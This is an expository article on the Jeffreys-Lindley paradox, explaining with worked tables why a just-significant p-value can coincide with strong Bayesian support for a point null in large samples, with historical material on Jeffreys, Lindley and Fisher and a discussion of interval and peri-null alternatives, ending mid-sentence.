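# Can the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox reconcile Bayesian and frequentist hypothesis testing?

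## What is the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox?

The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox is a conflict between two standard ways of testing a statistical hypothesis. In a large enough sample, a significance test can reject a hypothesis that a Bayesian test strongly supports on the same data. Significance tests belong to frequentist statistics, which treats a probability as the rate at which something would happen over many repetitions. Bayesian statisticians also use probability to express how credible a hypothesis is, and they revise that probability as data come in. The paradox is named after Harold Jeffreys, who worked it out in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley, whose 1957 article helped make it widely known. Shafer (1982) notes that Lindley was the first to call the disagreement a paradox.

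A simple example shows the paradox. Someone takes n independent measurements, say of the change in blood pressure after a new drug. Each measurement equals an unknown mean μ plus a random error from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a known standard deviation σ. The null hypothesis, H0, is that μ is exactly zero. The alternative, H1, is that μ has some other value. A null hypothesis that names one exact value is called a point null.

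Both tests need only the sample mean x̄ and its distance from zero in standard errors:

z = √n·x̄/σ

The standard error, σ/√n, is the typical distance between the sample mean and the true mean. It shrinks as the sample grows.

### The significance test

A frequentist supposes that the null is true, so that z follows the standard normal distribution and 5% of samples give a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, so z = 1.96 gives p = 0.05. Ronald Fisher, who promoted these tests in the early twentieth century, thought this a convenient threshold for calling a result significant. *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) recounts how researchers turned his rule of thumb into standard practice. Calculating the p-value requires no assumption about what μ might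 be if it is not zero.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson gave testing a different foundation in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). They doubted that any test based on probability could, by itself, provide valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis is true or false. They instead looked for a rule of behaviour that would not lead to error too often in the long run. A type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and its probability is the significance level, α. A type II error is the failure to reject a false null, and its probability is β. The power of the test, 1 − β, is the probability of detecting a real effect. Neyman and Pearson compared balancing the two risks to a court weighing the conviction of an innocent man against the acquittal of a guilty one, and they left the balance to the investigator.

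Neyman and Pearson's method became the standard way to choose a test. It fixes α and, among all the tests with that α, picks the one with the smallest β. One of their examples tests whether a normal mean is zero when the standard deviation is known. If the true mean can only be zero or positive, the best test at α = 0.05 rejects zero when x̄ is more than 1.645 standard errors above it, whatever the positive value is. If the mean may also be negative, no single test is best against every alternative, and the usual practice is to split the 5% between the two sides and reject when x̄ is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction.

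Unlike α, β depends on the true effect size and the sample size. If μ is really 0.2σ, the two-sided test at α = 0.05 misses this effect with probability 0.83 when n = 25, 0.48 when n = 100 and 0.02 when n = 400. The risk of rejecting a true null is 0.05 in all three cases. So with α fixed, a larger sample reduces only β.

### The Bayesian test

A Bayesian begins with a probability for each hypothesis. The ratio of the two, P(H0)/P(H1), is the prior odds, and the data change it into the posterior odds by a simple multiplication:

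posterior odds = BF01 × prior odds

The multiplier BF01 is the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under H0 divided by their probability under H1. For continuous measurements these are probability densities, but the reasoning is the same. A BF01 above 1 favours the null, while a value above 1 for its inverse, BF10, favours the alternative.

H0 specifies a single value of μ, so the normal distribution gives the probability of the data under H0 directly. But H1 covers every non-zero mean, and each gives the data a different probability. A Bayesian therefore averages these probabilities, weighting them by a prior distribution for μ under H1, to get the marginal likelihood of H1. The prior describes how plausible different effect sizes are before we see the data.

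A convenient prior for μ is a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation τ, the prior width. The sample mean then has a normal distribution centred on zero under both hypotheses, and only its spread differs. Under H0 the variance of x̄ is σ²/n, all of it measurement error. Under H1 it is τ² + σ²/n, since the true mean is itself uncertain. Dividing the first density by the second and writing the result in terms of z gives

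BF01 = √(1 + nτ²/σ²) · exp(−(z²/2) · nτ²/(nτ² + σ²))

The square root is the ratio of the two spreads, and it favours the null. The exponential factor counts against the null, more heavily the larger z is.

The analyst still has to choose τ. Setting τ = σ gives the prior about as much information as a single observation, and Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, calls this a principled default. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, use the same prior because it is close to the one Jeffreys recommended (a Cauchy distribution, which has heavier tails). But they find the choice of scale troubling and do not try to defend it.

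### One p-value, many sample sizes

Now let z equal 1.96, so that p = 0.05 whatever the sample size, and let the two hypotheses start at even odds. With τ = σ the formula becomes

BF01 = √(1 + n) · exp(−1.9208 · n/(n + 1))

and the posterior probability of the null is BF01/(1 + BF01). At n = 100, for instance, the square root is 10.05 and the exponential is 0.149. Their product is 1.50, and 1.50/2.50 = 0.60.

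| Sample size n | Observed mean x̄ | BF01 | Posterior probability of H0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96σ | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.62σ | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.28σ | 1.09 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.196σ | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.062σ | 4.64 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196σ | 14.7 | 0.94 |
| 16,818 | 0.0151σ | 19.0 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 0.0062σ | 46.3 | 0.98 |

A frequentist who works at α = 0.05 rejects the null in every row. A Bayesian finds mild evidence against it in the smallest samples. From n = 42 onwards, the Bayes factor is above 1, so a result that just reaches significance is evidence for the null. The posterior probability of the null passes 0.95 at n = 16,818. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) gives the same figure.

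The p-value and the posterior probability of the null are far apart even in small samples. With this prior, the posterior probability of the null never drops below 0.32 at z = 1.96, whatever the sample size. Berger and Sellke prove a more general bound. If the hypotheses start at even odds, and the prior under H1 is symmetric and never increases as μ moves away from zero, the posterior probability of the null is at least 0.30 when the p-value is 0.05. They treat the reversal in large samples as the extreme case of a conflict that also occurs in small ones. Cousins (2014), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, likewise counts the milder discrepancies as part of the paradox. However, the name most often refers to the reversal, which is what Lindley proved.

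### Lindley's result

Lindley (1957), in *A Statistical Paradox*, worked with the same normal mean but a slightly different prior. He gave the null a probability c and spread the remaining 1 − c evenly over an interval around the null value. He showed that for any c above zero, however small, and any significance level α, there is a sample size at which the observed mean differs significantly from the null value at level α while the posterior probability of the null is 1 − α. At the 5% level, for example, the test rejects a null that has a posterior probability of 95%.

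Lindley keeps σ, the prior and the significance level fixed and increases only n. Since z stays the same, the observed mean must shrink in proportion to 1/√n, as the second column of the table shows. Each row therefore describes a separate experiment that has just reached significance, not a later stage of one experiment that keeps collecting data.

Lindley points out that the prior need not be evenly spread, and that almost any prior will do if it puts a lump of probability on the null value and no lumps elsewhere. A bounded density is enough for the rest of the probability, and so is an unbounded one that does not rise too steeply near the null value. The prior odds strongly affect how soon the reversal comes, though they do not matter in the limit. With the normal prior and z = 1.96, Robert finds that a null that starts out ten times as probable as the alternative reaches a posterior probability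 of 95% at n = 164, while one that starts with a probability of one in ten needs about 1.36 million observations. A stricter significance level also postpones the conflict. By Lovric's calculation, a result just significant at the 2% level coexists with a 98% posterior probability for the null at about 538,000 observations, and one just significant at the 0.5% level coexists with a 99.5% posterior probability at about 105 million.

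Lindley's own numbers differ from those in the table. With c = ½ and σ = 1, his formula gives the null a probability of 0.85 at n = 10,000 and about 0.95 at n = 100,000. He puts the "strong contrast" at about n = 10,000, which does not agree with the values he tabulates. He also left the length of the interval out of his formula, as Maurice Bartlett pointed out the same year, so his figures hold only for an interval of length one. Neither slip affects the limit as n grows.

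Lindley applied the calculation to telepathy experiments in which a subject without telepathic ability would guess right one time in five. He found that a result just significant at the 5% level after 48 trials would leave an open-minded reader exactly as undecided as before.

### In what sense it is a paradox

The paradox involves no mathematical error. Robert explains that the two schools evaluate different objects. A p-value is a probability about possible samples, assuming the null is true, while a posterior probability is about the hypotheses, given the observed sample. The two need not agree, just as the share of members of parliament who are lawyers need not equal the share of lawyers who are members of parliament. The p-value also tests the null on its own, while the Bayes factor compares it with an alternative. Data that are improbable under the null may be even less probable under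 the alternative, averaged over its possible parameter values.

Wagenmakers and Ly call the result a veridical paradox, meaning that the contradiction is only apparent. Cousins, a particle physicist, uses "paradox" in the same sense and compares the result to the twin paradox in special relativity, which remains surprising even after a careful explanation removes the contradiction.

Robert goes further and denies that there is a statistical paradox, because real data do not keep z constant as n increases. If the null is false, z grows without limit and both tests eventually reject the null. If the null is true, z keeps varying around zero. This is correct, but the two tests can still conflict. When the null is true, a test at a fixed 5% level rejects it in one of every twenty large samples, and p lies between 0.01 and 0.05 in four out of five of those false rejections. At n = 10,000, the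 Bayes factor in the example favours the null throughout that range, so the two tests disagree in most of these errors.

The two tests calculate different quantities, which Cousins calls a "trivial" resolution of the paradox. He adds that many still find the size of the discrepancy unnerving, since both tests are meant to summarize what the same data show. Researchers use each test to decide whether to reject a hypothesis, and they cannot both reject it and keep it. Lindley objected to this use. He argued that if a significance level measures how much one should doubt the null, then 5% has to mean the same thing on different occasions, as a yard of cloth does. The table shows that it does not, at least for anyone who accepts the prior.

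Berger and Sellke anticipated the frequentist reply that p = 0.05 was never meant to measure how doubtful the null is. They answered that people carry out tests to learn whether hypotheses are true, and that they knew of no elementary textbook that warned readers how weak the evidence is at p = 0.05. They also restated the point in terms of frequencies, using the example of an astronomer who reviews many past tests in which the truth is now known and about half of the nulls were true. Among the results with z between 1.96 and 2, the astronomer finds that 30% of the nulls were true. Berger and Sellke show that in the long run this proportion cannot be less than 22%. It would be more than 80% if every test had 1,000 observations and the real effects were distributed according to the prior in the example. The 5% error rate is still correct, because it is the proportion of true nulls that are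 rejected, not the proportion of significant results in which the null is true.

The astronomer's count depends on how often nulls are true and how large real effects tend to be, whereas Neyman and Pearson's guarantee does not require knowing either. People who hold strictly to Neyman and Pearson's interpretation can accept every number in the table, but they must also accept the pair's own statement that their rule does not tell anyone whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case. Few users of significance tests keep to that limit, which is one reason the argument has lasted. Lovric wrote in 2025 that no consensus had emerged.

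Lindley noticed that nothing in Neyman and Pearson's theory justifies keeping the significance level α fixed as the sample grows. Wagenmakers and Ly think this could allow "some reconciliation". They suggest that a frequentist who minimised a weighted sum of α and the Type II error rate β, instead of fixing α, should reach conclusions similar to those of Jeffreys's Bayesian tests. If they are right, the paradox reflects how α is chosen at least as much as it reflects the difference between frequentist and Bayesian testing, though it is unclear how much disagreement would remain if α were chosen better.

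## Why does a larger sample turn a significant result into support for the null?

When the sample grows while z stays the same, the observed mean moves towards zero. The null predicts the new mean just as well as the old one, because its predictions concentrate around zero at the same rate. The alternative predicts it less and less well, because its prior spreads probability over a wide range of effects and a large sample rules out nearly all of them.

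The normal-mean example shows how fast this happens. Again let z = 1.96 and τ = σ. The table gives the probability, under each hypothesis, that the sample mean falls within a tenth of a standard error of the observed value. The last column gives the share of the alternative's prior that lies within two standard errors of the observed mean, which is roughly the share compatible with the data.

| n | Probability under H0 | Probability under H1 | BF01 | Share of the prior left standing |
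|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.17% | 2.02% | 0.58 | 40% |
| 100 | 1.17% | 0.78% | 1.50 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.17% | 0.25% | 4.64 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1.17% | 0.08% | 14.7 | 1.6% |

The Bayes factor rises only because the probability of the data under H1, averaged over its prior, falls. At n = 10, much of that prior is on effects that fit the data reasonably well. At n = 10,000, more than 98% of it is on effects that the data contradict, which lowers the average.

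Some non-zero values always fit the data better than zero. The best-fitting value is the observed mean, which makes the data 6.8 times as probable as the null does, whatever the sample size. But nobody chose that value in advance, and Wagenmakers and Ly call it cherry-picked. They point out that if it represented the whole alternative, no data could ever support the null. Averaging over the prior corrects for this selection, because the best-fitting value then counts only in proportion to its prior probability.

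The statistician Jack Good looked for ways to explain this without Bayesian methods. In one of his examples, which Wagenmakers and Ly simplify, a bag holds ten balls, and the null is that five are white and five black. Someone draws balls one at a time and puts each one back. Drawing 120 white balls in 200, 429 in 780 or 9,690 in 19,000 gives a p-value of about 0.006 each time, so a test at the 1% level rejects the null in all three cases. The first sample is 60% white, and it is 56 times as probable if the bag has six white balls as if it has five. The second is 55% white and about equally probable either way. The third is 51% white, and it is about 10¹³⁵ times as probable if the bag has five white balls as if it has six.

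Wagenmakers and Ly add that a frequentist could avoid the third rejection by choosing a different test statistic, such as the likelihood ratio between the null and its closest alternative. That works for a bag of ten balls, but a continuous mean has no closest alternative to zero, so someone has to decide how much weight to give nearby values.

### Jeffreys's two coincidences

Jeffreys explained the effect of sample size in 1936 with a simpler prior than the normal one. Suppose that the true mean, if it is not zero, is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of length m. Let the standard error, s = σ/√n, be much smaller than m. Now suppose that the sample mean falls in some short interval of length d.

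If there is a real effect, the probability of landing in that interval is about d/m. If there is none, the normal distribution gives a probability of

d/(s√(2π)) · exp(−z²/2)

Dividing the second probability by the first removes d and leaves the Bayes factor:

BF01 ≈ m/(s√(2π)) · exp(−z²/2) = (m/σ) · √(n/2π) · exp(−z²/2)

The range m stays the same as data accumulate, while s shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so m/s grows in proportion to √n. Cousins regards this growth at a fixed p-value as the deep issue behind the paradox. In large samples, the formula agrees with the one for a normal prior if m is about 2.5τ.

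Jeffreys also put the argument in words. An estimate within one standard error of zero is what one would expect if the true value were zero. But if the true value could have been anywhere in the range m, an estimate so close to zero is a remarkable coincidence. Its probability is 2s/m, which for m = 2.5σ is 8% at n = 100 and 0.8% at n = 10,000. When the estimate is many standard errors from zero, the coincidence is greater under the null. Jeffreys's rule was that "in each case we adopt the less remarkable coincidence."

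The switch comes where BF01 = 1, and solving for z gives

z² = ln(nm²/(2πσ²))

The break-even distance, measured in standard errors, therefore rises with the square root of the logarithm of n, very slowly but without limit.

Strictly, the verdict depends on the ratio of the standard error to the range, and sample size matters because it changes that ratio. Jeffreys said in 1937 that a difference of 1.0 ± 0.5 units may deserve further attention if it comes from five observations with a standard error of 1.2 units each, but not if it comes from 100 observations with a standard error of 5 units each. The estimate and its standard error are practically the same in both cases. By his general formula, the verdicts can differ only if the range is wider in the second case, as it is when the analyst scales the prior to the noise in a single observation.

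### The tests of 1934 to 1939

Etz and Wagenmakers trace modern work on Bayes factors largely to Jeffreys. His interest in the problem came from seismology, where he fitted curves to the times earthquake waves took to travel various distances. In 1934 he wrote to Fisher that the usual practice was to keep the last term of such a curve if it exceeded some arbitrary multiple of its standard error. He thought it should be possible "to frame a rule with some sort of argument behind it."

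His first article on such rules appeared the following year. One of its tests compares how common a property is in two populations. Jeffreys tabulated a case with two samples of equal size, where half of the first sample had the property. For each sample size, he gave the largest Bayes factor possible for the null, which occurs when half of the second sample also has the property, and the difference between the samples at which the evidence favors neither hypothesis. In 1936 he published a similar table for a coefficient fitted by least squares, using the condition z² = ln(2n/π). For a normal mean, this condition corresponds to a range m of 2σ.

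| n (in 1935, the size of each sample) | Largest BF01 (1935) | Break-even difference in standard errors (1935) | Break-even coefficient in standard errors (1936) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.65 | 1.86 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 17.8 | 2.40 | 2.54 |
| 10,000 | 56.4 | 2.84 | 2.96 |
| 100,000 | 178 | 3.22 | 3.33 |

The table shows the 1935 differences in standard errors, converted from the unit Jeffreys used. The two tests are for different problems, but their thresholds are close together and rise at almost the same rate.

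Jeffreys spelled out the conflict with ordinary practice in both articles. In 1935 he wrote that it was incorrect to call a difference significant when it reaches "any constant multiple of its standard error." In 1936, two decades before Lindley's article, he described the paradox when he observed that the usual rule, applied to 100,000 observations, would accept coefficients between 2 and 3.33 standard errors as genuine although the data had made them less probable.

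Lindley credited Jeffreys with noticing the difference, but said that Jeffreys stressed the similarity between his tests and Fisher's. Wagenmakers and Ly think this judgement needs revision. They find the dependence on sample size throughout 16 articles and two books that Jeffreys published between 1935 and 1957, and they argue that it was central to his method from the start. The tables and quotations support them on the theory, although Lindley's description fits much of what Jeffreys wrote about practice. The journal that had published their history printed a comment on it by J. L. Cherry in *The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* (Gray, Cherry and colleagues, 2023), together with the three-page *Reply to the Comment by J. L. Cherry*.

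### Why Jeffreys rejected a fixed threshold

Jeffreys did not regard the rising threshold as a defect, because he wanted a test that could support a null as well as count against it. *This behavior strikes us as ideal* quotes his explanation from the 1939 edition of *Theory of Probability*. Random error makes an estimate differ from zero even when the true value is zero, so a scientist who always adopts the estimate will reject even a true null. Jeffreys's test avoids this by counting small estimates in favour of the null.

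An estimate close to the null value should also support the null more strongly when it comes from a larger sample. Five heads in ten tosses are weak evidence that a coin is fair, and 500 heads in 1,000 are much stronger evidence. Similarly, in the normal example, a sample mean of exactly zero gives a Bayes factor of 3.3 for the null at n = 10 and 32 at n = 1,000. As the Bayes factor at z = 0 rises, it takes a larger z to bring it down to 1. Anyone who accepts that larger samples strengthen support for the null in this way has therefore accepted most of what produces the paradox.

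In 1937 Jeffreys asked what a person would have to believe for a fixed threshold to be right. One possibility, which he called "absurd", was that the prior probability of the null depends on the number of observations. In the running example, the null would have to start with a probability of 40% at n = 100, 6% at n = 10,000 and 0.7% at n = 1,000,000 for z = 1.96 to leave the two hypotheses equally probable. A researcher would have to become more confident that the drug works just by deciding to enrol more patients.

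The other possibility was that the chance of a real difference exceeding the standard error stays the same however small the standard error becomes. In the example, the prior width would always be about 6.4 standard errors, or 0.64σ at n = 100 and 0.064σ at n = 10,000, so the range of plausible drug effects would shrink as the trial grew. Bartlett defended something close to this in 1957, arguing that people plan large experiments when they expect small effects.

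Jeffreys's argument works against anyone who treats the threshold as the point where the data begin to count against the null. It is weaker against Neyman and Pearson, whose rule assigns no probability to the hypothesis. They can keep the threshold fixed without holding either of the beliefs Jeffreys ridiculed.

### Why he expected few conflicts

Still, Jeffreys repeatedly said that his tests and Fisher's would seldom disagree. The threshold changes so slowly with sample size that a rule of two or three standard errors is, in his words, "about right for ordinary numbers of observations." In 1938 he compared his version of the t-test, which applies when the standard deviation is unknown, with Fisher's 5% threshold. In samples of 5 to 30, results exactly at the threshold gave Bayes factors for the null between 0.52 and 0.72, so they favoured the alternative, but never by more than about two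 to one. He thought the 5% rule, used cautiously, agreed with his theory up to about 30 observations but was "definitely too lax" for large numbers.

Results on which the tests disagree should also be uncommon. In the normal example with n = 10,000, the two tests disagree when z lies between 1.96 and 3.03 in either direction. A true null produces such a result 4.8% of the time, and a real effect drawn from the prior produces one 0.9% of the time. If half of the nulls are true, the tests disagree in about one case in 36. Larger samples do not make disagreement much more common, since a true null gives a significant result at most 5% of the time.

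This reassurance depends on real effects being about as large as the prior implies. If the true mean is 0.025σ, which is very small relative to a prior of width σ, about 41% of samples of size n = 10,000 fall in the disputed region. Conflicts would therefore be common in a field that used this prior to study tiny effects with very large samples. Jeffreys thought results in the disputed region might point to some third explanation, since they are improbable under both hypotheses.

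Jeffreys's choice of comparison also made him less concerned about the conflict than later Bayesians. Wagenmakers and Ly explain that he matched p = 0.05 to a Bayes factor of 1, treating each as the dividing line in its own system. They object that few researchers would regard data at p = 0.05 as entirely uninformative, and that rejecting a hypothesis should require strong evidence. Lindley instead compared the p-value with the posterior probability of the null, which makes the gap look much larger.

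### The node of Venus

In 1937 Jeffreys wrote that he had met only one case in which the choice between the two criteria would affect the decision. It concerned the nodes of Venus, the points where the planet's orbit crosses a reference plane. These points drift slowly, and 12,319 observations suggested that they drifted more than theory allowed. The excess was 3.5 times its standard error and, if genuine, would have contradicted Einstein's law of gravitation.

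The probability of a random deviation this large is about 0.0004, so the excess would have been significant on any usual test. But Jeffreys calculated a Bayes factor of about 6 in favour of no excess. With even prior odds, that gives the null a probability of 86%.

The 1936 table would have led to the opposite conclusion. At n = 12,319, its formula puts the break-even point at 2.99 standard errors, and a coefficient of 3.5 standard errors gives a Bayes factor of 0.19, or about five to one in favour of a real excess. Jeffreys must therefore have used a wider prior for Venus. Wagenmakers and Ly report his result without the prior range, but it can be calculated from his general formula. A Bayes factor of 6 at z = 3.5 implies a range of about 6,900 standard errors, while the table's formula implies only 222 at this sample size. The evidence is balanced at a range of about 1,150 standard errors,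 and any narrower range would have favoured a real excess.

This makes Venus a weaker illustration of the paradox than it first appears. Jeffreys attributed the result to the "actual number and accuracy of the observations", but the factor of 6 also depends on how large an excess he thought possible before seeing the data. He may have had good astronomical reasons for a wide range, since the motion of a node could in principle have differed from theory by far more than the measurement error. But only readers who accept that range will find the calculation persuasive.

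Jeffreys raised the case with Fisher in a letter the same year. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had accepted the deviation as random because it was only one of 15 such quantities. Jeffreys pointed out that the probability of at least one in 15 deviating so far was only 0.006. He asked whether any other statistician on record had accepted a deviation beyond Fisher's 1% limit as random. He wrote that his own test supported Eddington's conclusion, though there was "not much to spare" and a specific systematic error would change the situation.

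Fisher replied that he was inclined to accept Eddington's judgement on an astronomical point, especially as Jeffreys's test seemed to confirm it. On the usual assumptions, however, he considered 0.006 easily small enough to claim significance, and he had no doubt that anyone whose theory required such a deviation would use it with complete confidence. He did not mention the number of observations, which is consistent with his published statement in 1934 that an accurately calculated p-value already fully accounts for sample size.

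Jeffreys answered that he and Fisher would disagree only "once in a blue moon", and that in those cases both of them would be somewhat doubtful. In a 1983 conversation with Lindley, he recalled that he and Fisher were great friends after that.

### The psychokinesis experiments

A much larger data set comes from experiments on psychokinesis, the supposed ability to influence physical events by thought. People tried to shift the output of an electronic random generator in a chosen direction. The astronomer William Jefferys (not Harold Jeffreys) and the philosopher Jan Sprenger have discussed these results in connection with the paradox.

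Dobyns reports 522,450 trials and 104,490,000 binary events, or 200 per trial. Hits in the intended direction exceeded the expected half by 18,471, for a hit rate of 50.018%. This gives z = 3.614 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.0003.

The null is that the true hit rate is exactly 50%. For the alternative, suppose every hit rate from 0 to 100% was equally probable beforehand. Every possible total number of hits is then equally probable, so the observed total had a probability of about one in 104 million. Under the null, its probability was about one in 8.8 million. The ratio of these probabilities is a Bayes factor of 11.9 in favour of no psychokinesis. If the two hypotheses were equally probable before the data, the null has a 92% probability after them.

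Under such a prior, a hit rate of 90% is as plausible as one of 50.02%. The data rule out nearly all of this range, which lowers the average likelihood under the alternative, as in the normal example. But few people who take psychokinesis seriously expect anyone to achieve a hit rate of 90%. If the uniform prior covers only hit rates from 45.8% to 54.2%, the Bayes factor falls to about 1. If it covers only 49.9% to 50.1%, the same data favour a real shift by about 42 to one.

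## Does the conflict depend on testing an exact value?

Every calculation so far gives a positive probability, usually one half, to a single exact value, such as a drug effect of zero or a hit rate of 50%. Many statisticians blame the paradox on this choice. They argue that hardly any drug has an effect of exactly zero, so nobody needs to test whether it does. Lovric holds that the paradox disappears if both schools test a range of negligible effects. Wagenmakers and Ly reply that it does not depend on exact values. Both claims are largely correct, but they concern different comparisons.

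### The case against exact nulls

The statisticians C. R. Rao and Miodrag Lovric stated the objection mathematically in 2016. A continuous probability distribution assigns zero probability to any single point. It also assigns zero probability to the set of all fractions, which includes every value a researcher can write as a finite decimal. Rao and Lovric conclude that any point null hypothesis about a normal mean has probability zero.

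The theorem assumes a continuous prior, which is the point in dispute. Jeffreys deliberately gave the null value a positive probability. The theorem also does not apply to a frequentist, for whom μ is a fixed number with no probability distribution. Whether zero should have positive probability depends on what is known about drugs or particles, not on measure theory.

Rao and Lovric recommend a test that Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed in 1954. The researcher chooses a margin δ, the smallest effect that would matter in practice. The null becomes |μ| ≤ δ, and the test rejects it only if the sample mean lies too far outside the margin for chance to explain.

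Lovric's 2025 paper applies this idea to the paradox. If z stays at 1.96 while n grows, the observed mean eventually falls well inside the margin. The Bayes factor's support for the interval null then grows without limit, and a frequentist who tests the same interval has no reason to reject it. Lovric refers to equivalence testing, which requires researchers to show that the effect is negligible. At the 5% level, the usual version requires the sample mean to lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside both ends of the interval. With δ = 0.01σ, a result at z = 1.96 passes once n reaches about 130,000. Lovric acknowledges that the agreement comes from a change on the frequentist side, since the Bayes factor favoured the null all along. Someone also has to choose δ, though he argues that it has a direct scientific meaning, unlike the width of a prior.

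*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wijayatunga, 2025) also describes the paradox as a conflict between statistical and practical significance. Its main example uses the psychokinesis counts, treated as ordinary success-or-failure trials. The 99% confidence interval for the success rate is 50.005% to 50.030%, which excludes 50%. But if any rate from 49.95% to 50.05% is practically equivalent to 50%, Wijayatunga would manually override the p-value and accept the null.

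This rule requires only that the confidence interval overlap the acceptable range. In a small sample the confidence interval is wide and overlaps almost any range, so researchers could accept the null simply because they have too little data. Wijayatunga also defines the range as a percentage of the null value, which leaves no range when that value is zero, as in the drug example. Practical significance is also the wrong standard for psychokinesis, because a genuine hit rate of 50.018% would be useless in practice but would still mean that thought can move matter.

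### Where an exact null is a serious hypothesis

Jeffreys's reason for the lump came from a problem the philosopher C. D. Broad had considered in 1918. Broad imagined a population of N members in which the number with some property was equally likely to be anything from 0 to N. If m members are examined and all have the property, the probability that the whole population has it is (m + 1)/(N + 1). So if 1,000 apple trees out of a million are examined and all bear apples, the probability that all million do is only about 0.1%. Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch found this preposterous and concluded that a general law must start with a positive probability that does not shrink as the population grows.

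Jeffreys also gave an example from genetics. A breeding experiment produces 459 offspring of one type and 137 of another, where Mendel's 3:1 ratio predicts 447 and 149. A geneticist would base the next prediction on 3:1 rather than 459:137, treating the exact ratio as a law.

Cousins finds such hypotheses throughout particle physics. In the standard theory, the photon's mass is exactly zero. One experiment in the 1980s looked for a forbidden decay of a particle called the kaon and aimed to detect it even if it happened only once in 10¹² decays. An extension of the theory allowed the decay at a rate of about one in 10¹⁷, so the null was strictly a range, but the range was about 100,000 times narrower than the measurement error. Cousins also describes nulls that nobody believed. Physicists tested the hypothesis that another particle, the B_s, never decays into two muons, although their theory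 predicted that it sometimes would. They wanted to confirm the decay and measure its rate.

Many statisticians in other fields see only nulls of this second kind. George Casella and Roger Berger (not the James Berger who wrote with Sellke) objected to giving the null a 50% prior probability, arguing that researchers do not run experiments they expect to fail half the time. Cousins also quotes Joseph Kadane, who looked for about 15 years for a null he might seriously believe and found one, which concerned an astrologer.

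The choice between testing a point and testing an interval therefore depends on the question. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, notes that a Bayes factor favouring exactly zero does not show that an effect is negligible in practice. An equivalence test also does not show that the effect is exactly zero.

### When a point can stand in for an interval

A point null can also serve as an approximation to a small interval. Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, give results on when this is valid. Casella and Berger (1987) replied that the type of precise null Berger and Delampady had in mind was not common. There is less dispute about the mathematics. *Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects in Additive Gaussian Process* (2026) proves for one class of models that the Bayes factor for an interval approaches the one for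 a point as the interval shrinks to zero.

According to Cousins, a small interval still produces the paradox if it is much narrower than the standard error, which must in turn be much smaller than the range of effects under the alternative. More data shrink the standard error, so a fixed interval eventually stops being much narrower than it. Judith Rousseau showed in 2007 that in large samples the Bayes factor for a point null approximates the one for an interval null only if the interval is extremely small.

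The running example shows where the two diverge. The interval null is that μ lies within 0.01σ of zero, with its probability spread evenly over that range. The alternative uses the normal prior with τ = σ, restricted to values outside the range. The sample mean is always 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the p-value for exactly zero is always 0.05. The p-value for the interval is the largest p-value for any value inside it.

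| n | BF01, point null | BF01, interval null | p-value for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 4.64 | 5.02 | 0.062 |
| 10,000 | 14.7 | 24.9 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 146 | over 10¹⁷ | 1.00 |

Up to about n = 1,000, the point is a good substitute for the interval. At n = 10,000, the standard error equals the margin and the approximation is poor. At n = 1,000,000, the sample mean is eight standard errors inside the nearer edge of the interval, so the data leave almost no doubt that the effect is negligible.

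In large samples the interval null gets more support than the point null, although critics of the Bayesian test might expect the approximation to fail in the other direction. The two schools converge in the last row because the frequentist p-value has risen from 0.05 to 1.00.

### Kelter's two cases

The statistician Riko Kelter argued in 2023 that the two schools agree once they decide whether exact hypotheses can be true. He first supposes that they can. The Bayesian test then correctly supports a true null, and the significance test seems to reject it wrongly. Kelter answers that the meaning of a p-value of 0.05 changes as the sample grows. He measures the evidence by how close the sample mean lies to each candidate value. With z fixed, the sample mean moves towards zero and ends up closer to zero than to any other value chosen in advance. The same p-value is then evidence for the null.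 Kelter reaches the same result with likelihood ratios and endorses Good's proposal to adjust p-values for sample size.

This produces agreement by redefining evidence. The frequentist who rejected the null at p = 0.05 now reads that p-value as support for it, which is the Bayesian conclusion. Kelter concedes that a sceptic can refuse his definition of evidence, and there is a good reason to do so. Some non-zero values fit the data better than zero at every sample size, so favouring zero over the whole alternative still requires a prior.

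In the second case, exact hypotheses are always false, and a point null is only shorthand for a small interval. Kelter adopts the condition from James Berger's 1985 textbook that the likelihood should vary by no more than about 5% across the interval. With z = 1.96 and n = 1,000, the interval can extend only 0.000387σ either side of zero. Kelter argues that if σ = 1 and researchers record measurements to two decimal places, they cannot measure such a narrow interval. A careful Bayesian would stop trusting the point-null test before the paradox appeared and test a wider interval, and a frequentist could do the same.

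Some of this argument fails. Kelter calculates that a margin of 0.01 meets the condition at n = 37, but the permitted margin at that sample size is only about 0.002, and it shrinks as n grows. The condition is also stricter than the Bayes factor requires. At n = 1,000, a margin of 0.01σ is 26 times wider than the condition allows, yet the table shows that it changes the Bayes factor by only 8%. Rounding single measurements to two decimals also doesn't limit the precision of their mean to two decimals, because rounding errors largely cancel in the average when the random error is much larger than the rounding.

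Still, in the second case, if both schools test the same interval and the data put μ well inside it, they agree that the effect is negligible, and neither has to reinterpret its own result. But this is a different question from whether μ is exactly zero, on which their disagreement remains. They can also disagree about the interval when the sample mean lies near its edge.

### The peri-null

Wagenmakers and Ly make a concession to the critics and drop the exact value. Their null, called a peri-null, says that μ comes from a narrow normal distribution centred on zero. Let its standard deviation be κ, with κ smaller than the prior width τ under the alternative. In units where σ = 1, the Bayes factor is

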